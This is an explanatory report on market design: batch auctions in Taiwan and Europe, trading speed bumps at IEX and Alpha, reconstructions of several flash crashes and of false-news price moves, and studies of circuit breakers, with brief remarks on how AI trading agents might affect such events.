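These estimates have some weaknesses. An auction market has no standing quotes between auctions, so the researchers used the orders left unfilled after each auction instead, and the spreads before and after the switch are not quite comparable. Without a record of failed orders, they also could not count races as Aquilina and colleagues did in London. South Korea also banned short selling (the sale of borrowed shares) in March 2020. Such bans tend to make trading more expensive, and if this one did, the comparison with Korea understates the rise in Taiwan's costs.

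Other studies of the switch are more favourable to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that Taiwan had narrower spreads and deeper order books after the change. Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-frequency firms and has a commercial interest in continuous markets, which is a reason to check its choice of comparison but not to dismiss the result.

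Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), whose work Aldridge summarises, found that the switch significantly improved liquidity and price efficiency for medium-sized and small companies, whose shares also earned unusually high returns around the switch. Price efficiency improved only marginally for large companies. Faster traders captured more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

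The two academic studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Indriawan and colleagues examined only the 100 largest companies, and the damage was concentrated in the most heavily traded third. In the least traded third, price impact rose by 33%, but a fall in the realized spread offset this, so trading costs did not change. If that pattern continues outside the top 100, it could explain the gains that Lee and colleagues found. Both studies are also consistent with ending the auctions having helped fast traders. Neither shows whether a typical small investor in a small company gained more from narrower spreads than they lost to faster traders.

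Taiwan has kept auctions for fractional-share trading, which serves small investors. Taiwan News reported a proposal in 2026 to cut the time between these auctions from five seconds to one.

### Why seconds are a weak test of milliseconds

Budish and colleagues proposed an auction every tenth of a second, fifty times as often as Taiwan's fastest schedule of one every five seconds. Both intervals give a market maker who is a few microseconds behind enough time to cancel a stale quote, so the longer one offers almost no extra protection from sniping. But it makes orders wait 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 50 milliseconds in the shorter one. If prices move randomly, the typical move over five seconds is about seven times (the square root of 50) as large as over a tenth of a second, and a market maker who wants to hedge in the futures market bears that risk.

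The 2020 switch therefore removed both protection from snipers and a long wait. Where Indriawan and colleagues found that costs rose, losing the protection evidently mattered more than ending the wait, and a tenth-of-a-second auction might have done better than either system. The end of the long wait may explain the improvement that Lee and colleagues found, but a shorter auction could have brought much of the same gain.

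The earlier cuts in the time between auctions are an even weaker test. A lead of microseconds was worth almost nothing when auctions ran every 25 seconds or every 5, so Twu and Wang's results concern waiting and order splitting. Auctions would also work differently if they ran every tenth of a second. At five-second intervals, 63% of auctions in large Taiwanese stocks ended without a trade. With fifty times as many auctions, fewer than 2% would produce a trade even if the number of trades doubled, so most investors would trade against orders already in the book, much as they do in a continuous market.

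Jagannathan (2022) tested how much the batch interval matters by taking orders from a continuous market and matching them in batches. One-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices as the original market, while one-minute batches made price crashes much less severe. The test kept every order unchanged, but real traders would change their orders under new rules, and batching is supposed to end sniping through that change.

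### Periodic auctions in Europe

Several European trading venues run periodic auctions beside the continuous order book, and many of these auctions last less than a second, which is much closer to the proposed length. Large investors trade in dark pools to avoid revealing their plans. When an EU law, MiFID II, capped dark trading in 2018, some of these orders moved to periodic auctions, and the auctions grew.

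The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, investigated whether the auctions were a way around the caps. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on frequent batch auctions under MiFID II* (2019) lists four features that ESMA identified as typical of the auctions: they are short, reveal little before a trade, keep prices within the best bid and offer, and let a broker match its own clients' orders with each other.

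The most important finding in ESMA's *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) was that, as Aldridge reports, traders had pegged 99.9% of the orders to reference prices from elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. For example, if the best bid on the main exchange is €9.99 and the best offer is €10.01, two orders pegged to the midpoint trade at €10.00. If both quotes rise by five cents, the prices of the pegged orders do too.

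Pegging protects these orders from becoming stale, provided that the auction venue updates its reference price quickly. But pegged orders don't reflect traders' own estimates of what the share is worth, so the auction depends on the continuous market to find the new price first. In Budish and colleagues' proposal, rival bids within the auction find that price. ESMA proposed to treat systems that trade only at the midpoint as not forming prices. It also wanted venues to tell participants when an auction has started, so that others could respond with their own orders.

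European data are therefore poor evidence about a market that runs entirely on short auctions, but they give some idea of what happens to the losses from stale quotes. In the preprint *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, Zhang and Ibikunle (2021) linked sub-second auctions to lower losses to better-informed traders, as the theory predicts. They thought the auctions had made up for a small part of the liquidity lost to the caps on dark trading. The later journal version, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, associates the auctions themselves with a significant decline in liquidity and price efficiency. The change between versions shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the auctions from those of the caps. The caps pushed orders into the auctions, so both changed at the same time and in the same stocks.

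ESMA (2026) found that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while periodic auctions, closing auctions and trading directly with dealers grew. By April 2026, periodic auctions handled 13% of European share trading and continuous order books 52%, according to *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), which is published by Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm. As more orders trade elsewhere at prices taken from the continuous order books, fewer orders remain on those books to set prices.

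The United States has moved more slowly. In 2021, the exchange operator Cboe won approval to run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller stock exchanges.

### A delay for everyone

IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays all incoming messages by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre before they reach the order book. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes the delay as a way to reduce fast sniping and notes that Budish urged the SEC, in a letter about IEX's application, to consider batch auctions.

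The delay does not work by slowing snipers relative to market makers. Suppose a price changes on another exchange at time zero. A sniper's order gets to IEX after 200 microseconds and a market maker's cancellation after 210. IEX's own computers learn of the change after 250. These invented numbers show when each message takes effect, with the last column using a one-millisecond delay on orders that take a quote:

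| Message | No delay | 350 microseconds for everyone | 1,000 microseconds for takers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper's order | 200 | 550 | 1,200 |
| Market maker's cancellation | 210 | 560 | 210 |
| Exchange's own repricing | 250 | 250 | 250 |

When the delay applies to every trader, the sniper's order still arrives ten microseconds before the cancellation. The delay helps only because the exchange itself is exempt. A trader can ask IEX to peg an order to the midpoint of prices across all exchanges, and IEX then moves that order at 250 microseconds, before the sniper's order arrives at 550. At first, IEX did not protect ordinary displayed quotes this way, although the rest of the market relies on them to judge what a share is worth.

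In 2020 IEX extended the protection to displayed quotes with an order type called D-Limit. IEX uses a published formula to predict from the quotes on other exchanges when a price is about to change. For example, when the best bids on several exchanges disappear in quick succession, the formula signals that the price is about to fall, and IEX automatically lowers its D-Limit bids. The signal is active for only a second or two per stock on a typical day, but a large share of the orders that trade against quotes arrive then.

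Citadel Securities asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the SEC's approval of D-Limit. It argued that the order type discriminated against traders who take quotes and would leave ordinary investors' orders unfilled when a displayed price vanished before those orders arrived. The court rejected the challenge in July 2022, holding that the SEC had enough evidence for its view that D-Limit would mainly affect firms racing ahead of a price change and would encourage others to display better quotes.

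Rival exchanges had raised a different objection to the basic delay in 2016. US rules require brokers to respect the best displayed price on any exchange, as long as the quote is immediately accessible, and the rivals argued that a delayed quote does not qualify. The SEC decided that the delay was too short to matter. Brokers that want shares on several exchanges can also work around a fixed delay by sending their IEX orders 350 microseconds early, so that all their orders take effect together.

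### A delay for takers only

The Canadian exchange Alpha chose the other design in September 2015. It imposed a random delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that would trade immediately. Traders who posted quotes of at least a minimum size could enter and cancel them without delay. Under this design, even a slow market maker can cancel in time, as the last column of the table shows. In the earlier example with a $90 prize and five equally fast firms, the market maker's expected loss to snipers falls from $72 to zero.

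The same rule lets a market maker avoid trading with people who have no special information. Suppose a pension fund wants 5,000 shares and sees 1,000 on offer at each of five exchanges, including Alpha. It sends five orders at once, and four trade within half a millisecond. The market maker on Alpha sees those trades, guesses that someone is buying a large amount and cancels its offer before the fifth order gets through the delay. The fund gets 4,000 shares at the offered prices and pays more for the rest. Because Alpha's delay is random, the fund cannot time its orders to arrive together, as it could with IEX's fixed delay.

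*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found this pattern in Canadian data. Market makers on Alpha avoided many of the large orders that move prices and traded mostly with small, harmless ones. Market makers on other exchanges then faced a riskier mix of orders and lost more, and trading costs rose across the whole market. However, a 2018 Bank of Canada working paper by Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that market-wide costs had changed. Alpha also changed its fees at the relaunch to pay traders who took quotes, which attracted small investors' orders regardless of the delay. The evidence that the mix of trading partners shifted is therefore stronger than the evidence that investors overall were harmed.

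Fund managers and brokers who handle large orders object to taker-only delays because displayed quotes may disappear as they try to trade. Exchanges whose market makers are left with the riskier orders also object. Market makers generally like the delays. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a Cboe proposal to delay takers by four milliseconds, saying Cboe had not shown that the discrimination was fair. It approved D-Limit six months later. One difference is that a taker-only delay lets the market maker cancel for any reason, while D-Limit moves a quote only when a public formula triggers the move. The US futures regulator was more permissive and in 2019 let the exchange operator ICE add a three-millisecond delay for takers in its gold and silver futures.

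### News that takes seconds to interpret

All these delays are far too short to matter when a language model reads a court ruling. Suppose one trading firm's agent needs 1.2 seconds to interpret it and a market maker's model needs 1.9. For 0.7 seconds the agent can trade against a quote that the market maker does not yet know is stale. The table gives the chance that the agent gets such a trade if the ruling comes out at a random moment:

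| Rule | Chance that the agent reaches the stale quote |
|---|---|
| Continuous book | 100% |
| IEX's 350-microsecond delay | 100% |
| Alpha's delay of up to 3 milliseconds | 100% |
| Auction every tenth of a second | 100% |
| Auction every 5 seconds | 14% |
| Auction every 25 seconds | 3% |

When auctions run every five seconds, the agent succeeds only if one falls within the 0.7-second gap, which has a 14% chance of happening (0.7 / 5). Of the rules that exchanges have tried, only auctions as far apart as Taiwan's would give much protection against a faster reader.

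D-Limit could help a little after the first trades. Once the agent buys on other exchanges and quotes there begin to move, IEX's formula may reprice the offers that remain. That protects them from traders who follow the agent, but not from the agent itself if it trades on IEX first or times its orders to reach all exchanges at once.

Lengthening a taker-only delay to one second would make the problem on Alpha much worse. If prices move randomly, the typical move in a second is about 22 times the typical move in two milliseconds. A market maker could watch every other market during that second and honour only the trades that had turned out well for it, so few investors would rely on its quotes.

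A longer auction avoids this flaw because nobody can act after seeing everyone else's trades, but all investors have to wait whether or not there is any news. Taiwan's experience suggests that the harm from waiting is tolerable for the largest companies' shares and greater for small companies' shares. This is a problem because an agent that reads a ruling or a post about a small company is likely to have few rivals and many stale quotes to trade against. The Taiwanese studies also average over whole trading days, and the exchange closes hours before the US inflation and jobs reports come out. They therefore measure the harm from five-second auctions on ordinary days much better than the losses such auctions would prevent after an official release.

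## Reconstructions of flash crashes

Daily averages hide the occasional few minutes when a market breaks down. A flash crash is a large price move that mostly reverses within minutes and that no change in fundamentals explains. After the largest ones, regulators and academics used trading records to work out who bought, who sold and who stopped quoting.

A flash crash can start when someone places a large order while few others are willing to trade, or when traders withdraw their offers around news. False news can cause a similar price move if traders believe it or their programs act on it.

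### How an order book empties

How far an order moves the price depends on depth, the number of contracts traders are willing to buy or sell at and near the best price. In the invented order book from the first section, buyers wanted 200 contracts at $99.99, 300 at $99.98 and 400 at $99.97. Selling 600 contracts pushes the price down to $99.97. Suppose traders now cut their bids to a tenth, to 20, 30 and 40 contracts at those prices, and the amount keeps rising by ten with each cent below that. Selling 600 contracts then pushes the price down to $99.90, nine cents below the best bid instead of two.

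When prices fall fast, market makers have good reasons to cut their offers to buy, because the sellers may know something they don't and each purchase adds to a holding that is losing value. At the same time, the fall can trigger stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level.

A flash crash can happen even when some market makers stay in the market. In the small flash events that Aquilina, Ysusi and Eyles studied in UK shares, high-frequency firms kept posting offers, but trades used them up faster than firms replaced them. Firms also moved existing offers to worse prices.

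### 6 May 2010: a large order in a thin market

The most thoroughly investigated flash crash began in the main S&P 500 futures contract. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published a joint report on it in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the report.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. buy orders for the futures had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. A fund company then began selling a very large number of them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

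| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures fall about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had recently bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
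| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses the futures for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| About 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. It finished in 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using several programs and human traders.

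High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong this feedback could be. Let B be the number of contracts per minute that trade for unrelated reasons, and c the number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, including the first. Volume per minute then settles at

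B / (1 − 0.09c)

If each contract the program sells trades once, total volume is 10% above B. With five trades per contract, volume is 82% above B, and with ten, it is ten times B. With twelve or more, volume keeps rising until the program has nothing left to sell. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, although not all of those contracts came from the program.

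By 2:45:28 buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's depth. The exchange's system halted trading for five seconds because a chain of stop-loss orders was about to push the price too far. During the halt traders could enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then set the reopening price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the halt with the recovery.

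CME had an interest in that conclusion, and a single case cannot show what would have happened without a pause. But the sequence of events supports the idea that buyers returned. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, yet prices rose during this faster selling. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to lower the price once demand had returned.

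Individual shares did not recover as soon as futures did. Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically when prices dropped. Staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Meanwhile, small investors' orders reached exchanges where almost nobody was buying. Some traded at one cent or $100,000 against placeholder quotes, which market makers posted only because they were required to quote. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

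### The dispute over blame

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined trades in the same futures contract on 6 May and the three days before. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because they traded extremely often and kept small positions. They measured how these accounts' holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved. The pattern during the fall was almost the same as on the earlier days, but slower market makers changed their behaviour.

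The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so the high-frequency traders could have absorbed the difference only by taking far more risk than usual.

But unchanged behaviour can still do harm when the market is thin. On the three earlier days, the high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases at the best selling price, but 58% of the last 100 purchases before that price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues regard this as consistent with sniping. These traders therefore often used up the last offers at a price, which matters more when there are few offers at higher prices.

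The academic study and the official report largely agree, but they are not independent. The agencies drew on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The futures records cover only completed trades, so the study could not track cancelled orders.

Press reports named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. The company said its sales were about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That is a weak defence, because the program was aiming for 9% of volume during the minutes it ran. Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have forced the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever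 price is available.

In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places large orders to mislead other traders and cancels the orders before they are filled. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. By the CFTC's account, he switched off his main program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. His false orders may have made the market more fragile, but they do not explain why prices fell so steeply over the next five minutes.

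CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence better than blaming the seller or the fast traders alone. The large sale started the sharpest part of the fall, and the lack of buyers determined how far it went.

### 15 October 2014: the hour after a release

US Treasuries, the federal government's bonds, had a similar swing in 2014, about an hour after an official release. Staff from five agencies, including the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015), reported their investigation of it in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*.

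At 8:30 a.m. the monthly retail sales report showed that sales excluding cars had fallen 0.2%, when economists had expected them to rise 0.2%. Judging by earlier reports, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield on ten-year bonds by about two basis points, but the yield fell by 11 basis points in 25 minutes. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises.) Many investors had bet on higher interest rates and were already closing those bets, which may explain some of the excess.

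From 9:33 the yield fell another 16 basis points in six minutes, then rose most of the way back in the next five. The staff found no news that could explain it. Since 1998 the yield had moved over a wider range in a single day than it did that day only three times, each time after important policy news.

Traders had withdrawn many of their offers just before 8:30, as they normally do before a release, and put them back right after. Depth then shrank again over the next hour, and between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about a fifth of its usual level for that time of day. A $100 million trade, large but not unusual, would have moved the price a long way. Even so, trading never stopped, volume was six to ten times normal, and prices moved in small steps.

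To reduce their risk, automated firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, offered smaller amounts but kept their bid-ask spreads narrow. Banks reduced theirs by widening their spreads, and for short periods they offered few or no bonds for sale. As prices rose, the automated firms' share of trading in ten-year bonds reached 74%. Some of their programs limited the swing by continuing to make markets, while others drove it by buying into the rise and selling into the fall.

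The staff could not identify what started the swing. They found no exceptionally large trade, and no group changed its holdings much during those 12 minutes. Two early futures orders, for about $300 million and $210 million, reduced the depth, but the market usually absorbs orders of that size. A burst of cancellations slowed the futures exchange's computers, but the staff did not know whether this contributed. They also lacked records of dealers' trades with customers and of interest-rate swaps and options, any of which could have started the swing.

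The retail sales report may explain why depth was low at 9:33, but not why the price swung at that moment. A study limited to the first seconds after the release would have missed the episode.

### 7 October 2016: sterling after midnight

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds. Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) examines the order book of a platform that handles 5% to 10% of trading in this currency pair.

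In the minute before the fall, the ten best price levels on each side held about £60 million of orders. Sellers began to outnumber buyers at 00:07:00, and 17 seconds later there were almost no orders to buy sterling. Some buyers returned after about half a minute, but many left again shortly after 00:09. Depth began to recover at about 00:09:30.

The researchers then used the market's past behaviour to estimate that the observed selling should have moved the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. Sterling fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which a large sell order might cause. By this estimate, the selling explains less than a third of the whole fall. The estimate comes from one platform and from calmer periods, but the gap is so large that a shortage of buyers is the most plausible explanation for much of the rest.

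An official inquiry by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reached a similar view. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) attributed sterling's fall to several factors, above all the time of day and sales by traders who were hedging options. Salmon's Bank of England speech *Market Functioning* (2017) also cited stop-loss orders and the withdrawal of both human and automated traders.

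Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018), in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, used trades in currency derivatives that firms had reported to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In the 21 minutes around the fall, dealers' trading dropped to less than 1% of its normal volume, and the cost of buying and then selling rose to about 60 times its usual level. Dealers normally pass on risk by trading with one another, but those trades fell from 61% of transactions to 2%. Dealers could therefore hedge only about a third of their client trades, which gave them a reason to stop quoting. Hedge funds and other financial firms bought instead, at lower prices.

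Several newspapers had blamed the fall in sterling on an online Financial Times story about Brexit. Investigators found no definitive evidence that either the story or a mistyped order was the single cause, according to City AM's *Out-of-depth traders among reasons for the seriousness of last year’s sterling flash*, but The Independent reported that they could not rule out a mistyped order. Investigators therefore explained why the fall became so large better than how it began.

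An automatic pause in sterling futures may have worsened the crash, because some market makers relied on futures prices to set their own quotes. In 2010, by contrast, stock index futures recovered after a pause. A pause may help traders in the paused market but deprive traders elsewhere of a price they need.

### False news in 2013 and 2025

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility. The S&P 500 fell about 0.9% in roughly three minutes, a temporary loss of about $136 billion, and had recovered by about 1:13.

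The message came from a real and trusted account, and thousands of users repeated it. Trading programs could read it too, because vendors had begun adding Twitter posts to their news feeds. AP staff soon warned that someone had hacked the account, Twitter suspended it, and the White House said the president was unhurt.

The false headline of 7 April 2025 came from a chain of reports, not a single forger. Shares were falling because of new US tariffs. On Fox News that morning, an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., accounts on X claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The financial news channel CNBC repeated the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a headline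 based on that banner.

The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% early that morning and was up 3.4% at its peak after the headline, a rise of about 8.5% from low to high, although some of that rise came before the headline spread. The White House called the report fake news, CNBC corrected it on air and Reuters withdrew its story. Most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour.

CNBC later said it had aired the unconfirmed claim while trying to find out why the market was moving, so the price rise helped spread the story that traders were using to justify it. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries but not China, so the claim, though false, had been plausible.

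US regulators have not published a reconstruction from trading records for either episode. The speed of the first moves suggests that programs took part, but people can also sell within seconds of reading that a president is injured. The evidence that programs traded on the news is therefore much weaker than the evidence about market depth in 2010, 2014 and 2016.

### What carries over to AI agents

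A program that looks for "explosion" and "White House" would probably have sold on the AP post, but a language model could have noticed that no other reporter at the White House had mentioned explosions. In 2025, it could have compared the headline with a transcript of the interview. Counting sources would have failed then, because Reuters relied on CNBC and the market's rise looked like further confirmation.

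A trader may not want to wait to check a headline. Suppose a headline has a 95% chance of being true, and a trade makes $100 if the headline is true and loses $100 if it is false. Trading immediately earns $90 on average. A perfect check would avoid the loss, but checking first earns more only if the delay loses less than about 5% of the gain. If the trader missed 78% of the price move during a two-second check, as would have happened after the economic releases in Chordia and colleagues' fund data, checking first would earn only $21 on average.

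Both false stories moved prices over several minutes, so a two-second check would have taken only a small part of that time. As more agents read headlines quickly, however, prices will react sooner, and an agent that stops to check will miss more of the move. Agents that read better may therefore trade on false news even when they could detect it.

Agents built on the same model add a different risk, which is that they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of accepting a particular false story. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least six accept it is about three in a million. If they all use the same model and sources, the chance that all ten accept it could be as high as 5%. Even if the shared model had an error rate of only 1%, the story would fool all ten far more often than it would fool most of ten unrelated agents with a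 5% error rate. Real agents fall between these extremes because their owners give them different data and instructions. The IMF has warned about AI trading models that respond alike, rely on a few providers or encounter disinformation, but this is a forecast rather than a finding from a crash. Experiments that give agents the same false information can test the idea more directly.

The 2010 flash crash suggests that agents could also fail together by withdrawing at the same time. An agent told to sell 75,000 contracts might notice that the price was collapsing and stop, which the fund company's program did not do. But if the agents that would otherwise buy are equally cautious, they may all stop too, as many market makers' systems did that afternoon. This could leave the market without buyers even if each firm was right to withdraw.

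Language models' response times limit which crashes they could affect. A model that needs two seconds per decision could make about eight decisions before buyers disappeared in the sterling crash, but about 360 during the 12-minute swing in Treasuries. Slow agents are therefore more likely to deepen or cushion a crash than to start it.

### Why these cases cannot give a crash rate

Investigators reconstruct days when something went wrong, but to estimate how often a large sale causes a crash, they would also need to count similar sales that caused none. In the year before May 2010, other traders or the same fund company had twice sold at least as many futures contracts in a day without a comparable crash. The Treasury inquiry likewise found orders as large as those of 15 October on ordinary days.

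Counting only the crashes gives a very imprecise rate. The three large ones from 2010 to 2016 suggest one every two to three years, but with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 11 years to five every four years. Even that range assumes a constant rate and no missed crashes, and it is based on a period that begins and ends with a crash.

The number of flash crashes also depends on how large a move must be to count as one. The New York Fed's *Anatomy of flash events* compares the fall in sterling, a move of more than 50 standard deviations, with a move in the yen of about five. Counting moves as small as the yen's would make the total much higher, and including the small events in UK shares would add many more.

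A period without crashes is not much more informative. If AI agents traded for a year of 250 trading days without causing a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year, at the same level of confidence. The rate could also change as more agents enter the market, or after a single update to a model that many of them share.

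## Studies of circuit breakers and trading halts

Exchanges have halted trading many thousands of times since the pause in S&P 500 futures in May 2010, so researchers have far more halts to study than flash crashes. Their main difficulty is that circuit breakers stop trading only when prices are already turbulent. A share may still be volatile after a halt because the halt failed or because the news was dramatic, and a share that is calm might have calmed down anyway.

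### Types of halt and current limits

A halt stops everyone's trading in a market or a security, unlike the proposed AI kill switches, which would stop individual firms' systems. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European regulator ESMA, summarises the US rules for shares. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) lists the rules for S&P 500 futures as of July 2024.

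| Type of halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| Single share | Best quotes stay at the edge of the price band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| S&P 500 futures | Price moves 6 ticks in a millisecond or 18 ticks in a second | 5 seconds |
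| S&P 500 futures, outside regular share-trading hours | Price moves 3.5% within an hour | 2 minutes |
| Company news | The exchange's judgment | Varies |

A price band is a range around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the quotes stay at either limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The futures limits are much tighter, and the exchange updates them monthly. Eighteen ticks is 4.5 index points, which was less than 0.1% of the index in mid-2024.

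These rules leave gaps around official releases. When the Consumer Price Index comes out at 8:30 a.m., the limits for shares are not yet in force, so only the futures rules apply. The market-wide limits also apply only to falls, so no rise in the S&P 500 after the false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 could have triggered a market-wide halt.

In December 2014, CME stopped trading in wheat futures for just ten seconds after the price fell 1.6% in one second on worries about Russian export curbs, according to Reuters' *CME Group imposes rare halt on wheat futures trading* (2014). Wheat reopened at $6.55 a bushel, one cent above its low, so the price steadied but did not recover.

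### Arguments for and against stopping trade

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. A presidential working group advised that halts should be rare and coordinated across markets, according to the Chicago Fed.

One argument for halts is that they help sellers find buyers. A fund that would buy a share at $90 may stay out of a collapsing market if it cannot tell whether its order will trade at $88 or $96. During a halt, it can post an order and see what others are offering. A halt also gives people time to read a document or check a headline. In 2013, for example, the White House took only minutes to deny the false report of explosions, although share prices fell far too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

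The argument against halts is that they block trades people often have good reasons to make. An investor who needs cash or wants to reduce a risk cannot trade during a halt, and if news has lowered a share's value, a halt only delays the new price. Guillaumie and colleagues therefore separate price swings that reflect news from temporary swings caused by traders who have no new information. Halts should help mainly with the temporary swings, but a price limit applies to both kinds.

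### The magnet effect

Some economists also argue that the prospect of a halt makes a fall worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this magnet effect in a market where everyone has the same information and nobody panics.

In the model, optimistic investors borrow money from pessimistic ones to hold extra shares. Suppose an optimist with $100 borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If prices fall 10%, the optimist has $80 left and can sell some shares to limit the risk. Once the market closes, the optimist can't sell, and a large enough fall before it reopens could wipe out the $80 and leave the lender without full repayment. The optimist therefore can't hold any shares bought with borrowed money when the market closes.

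Someone else has to buy the shares, so at the limit the price must be low enough for a pessimist to want them, even if pessimists own little of the market's wealth. Optimists foresee this and start selling earlier, which pushes the price closer to the limit.

An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), includes a numerical example with a 5% limit that closes the market for the rest of the day. The share price's daily volatility stays close to 3% without a circuit breaker, but with one it reaches 6% at the limit if the price gets there a quarter of the way through the session. The effect is smaller late in the day because investors face a shorter closure.

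Suppose prices move randomly and the market is 1% above the limit. By a rough calculation, the chance of reaching the limit within half an hour is about 23% if volatility is 3% a day and about 55% if it is 6%. In the model, volatility rises gradually towards 6%, so the difference would be smaller.

The circuit breaker in the example also does some good. Days on which the gap between the highest and lowest price exceeds 6.5% become less common, although days with a gap of 4.5% to 6.5% become more common. The circuit breaker's pull depends on how long investors expect to be locked in, so a 15-minute halt should have a much weaker pull than a closure for the day.

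Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the researchers tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest limit at each moment, which gave them far more data than the few actual halts. Volatility and trading rose as the market approached the limit, and volatility rose faster close to it. This matches the model, but a market that has just fallen 6% is usually turbulent whether or not there is a limit at 7%.

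Brogaard and Roshak (2016), as summarised by Guillaumie and colleagues, however, found no magnet effect. US regulators had introduced single-share circuit breakers for some shares before others, so they could compare shares with and without the rule as prices fell. Extreme moves became rarer under the rule, apparently because well-informed traders held back to avoid a halt. In the nine laboratory markets of *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, people traded earlier when a closure was possible, but prices did not stray further from the asset's true value. The evidence that traders bring sales forward is therefore stronger than the evidence that this makes crashes worse, and short pauses in single shares may have little magnet effect.

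AI agents could strengthen the effect if their owners gave them similar loss limits. An agent that knows the rule can continuously calculate the distance to the limit and sell before people notice how close it is.

### Four days in China and four halts in 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent year for Chinese shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit and then, within seven minutes of the reopening, the 7% limit. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

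Liu (2023) found signs of contagion in the last minutes before the market closed on 4 January. When one group of shares fell by 1%, another fell by about 0.8% three seconds later. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts delayed price discovery and increased volatility.

The second fall was fast on both days, which looks like a magnet effect. The limits were only two percentage points apart, and investors who did not sell at once risked being unable to sell for the rest of the day. But a market that has just fallen 5% can easily lose another 2%, and we can't separate the two explanations with only two days of data and no comparable market. The index rose 2% on the day after the suspension, which is consistent with the rule having done harm but also with an ordinary rebound.

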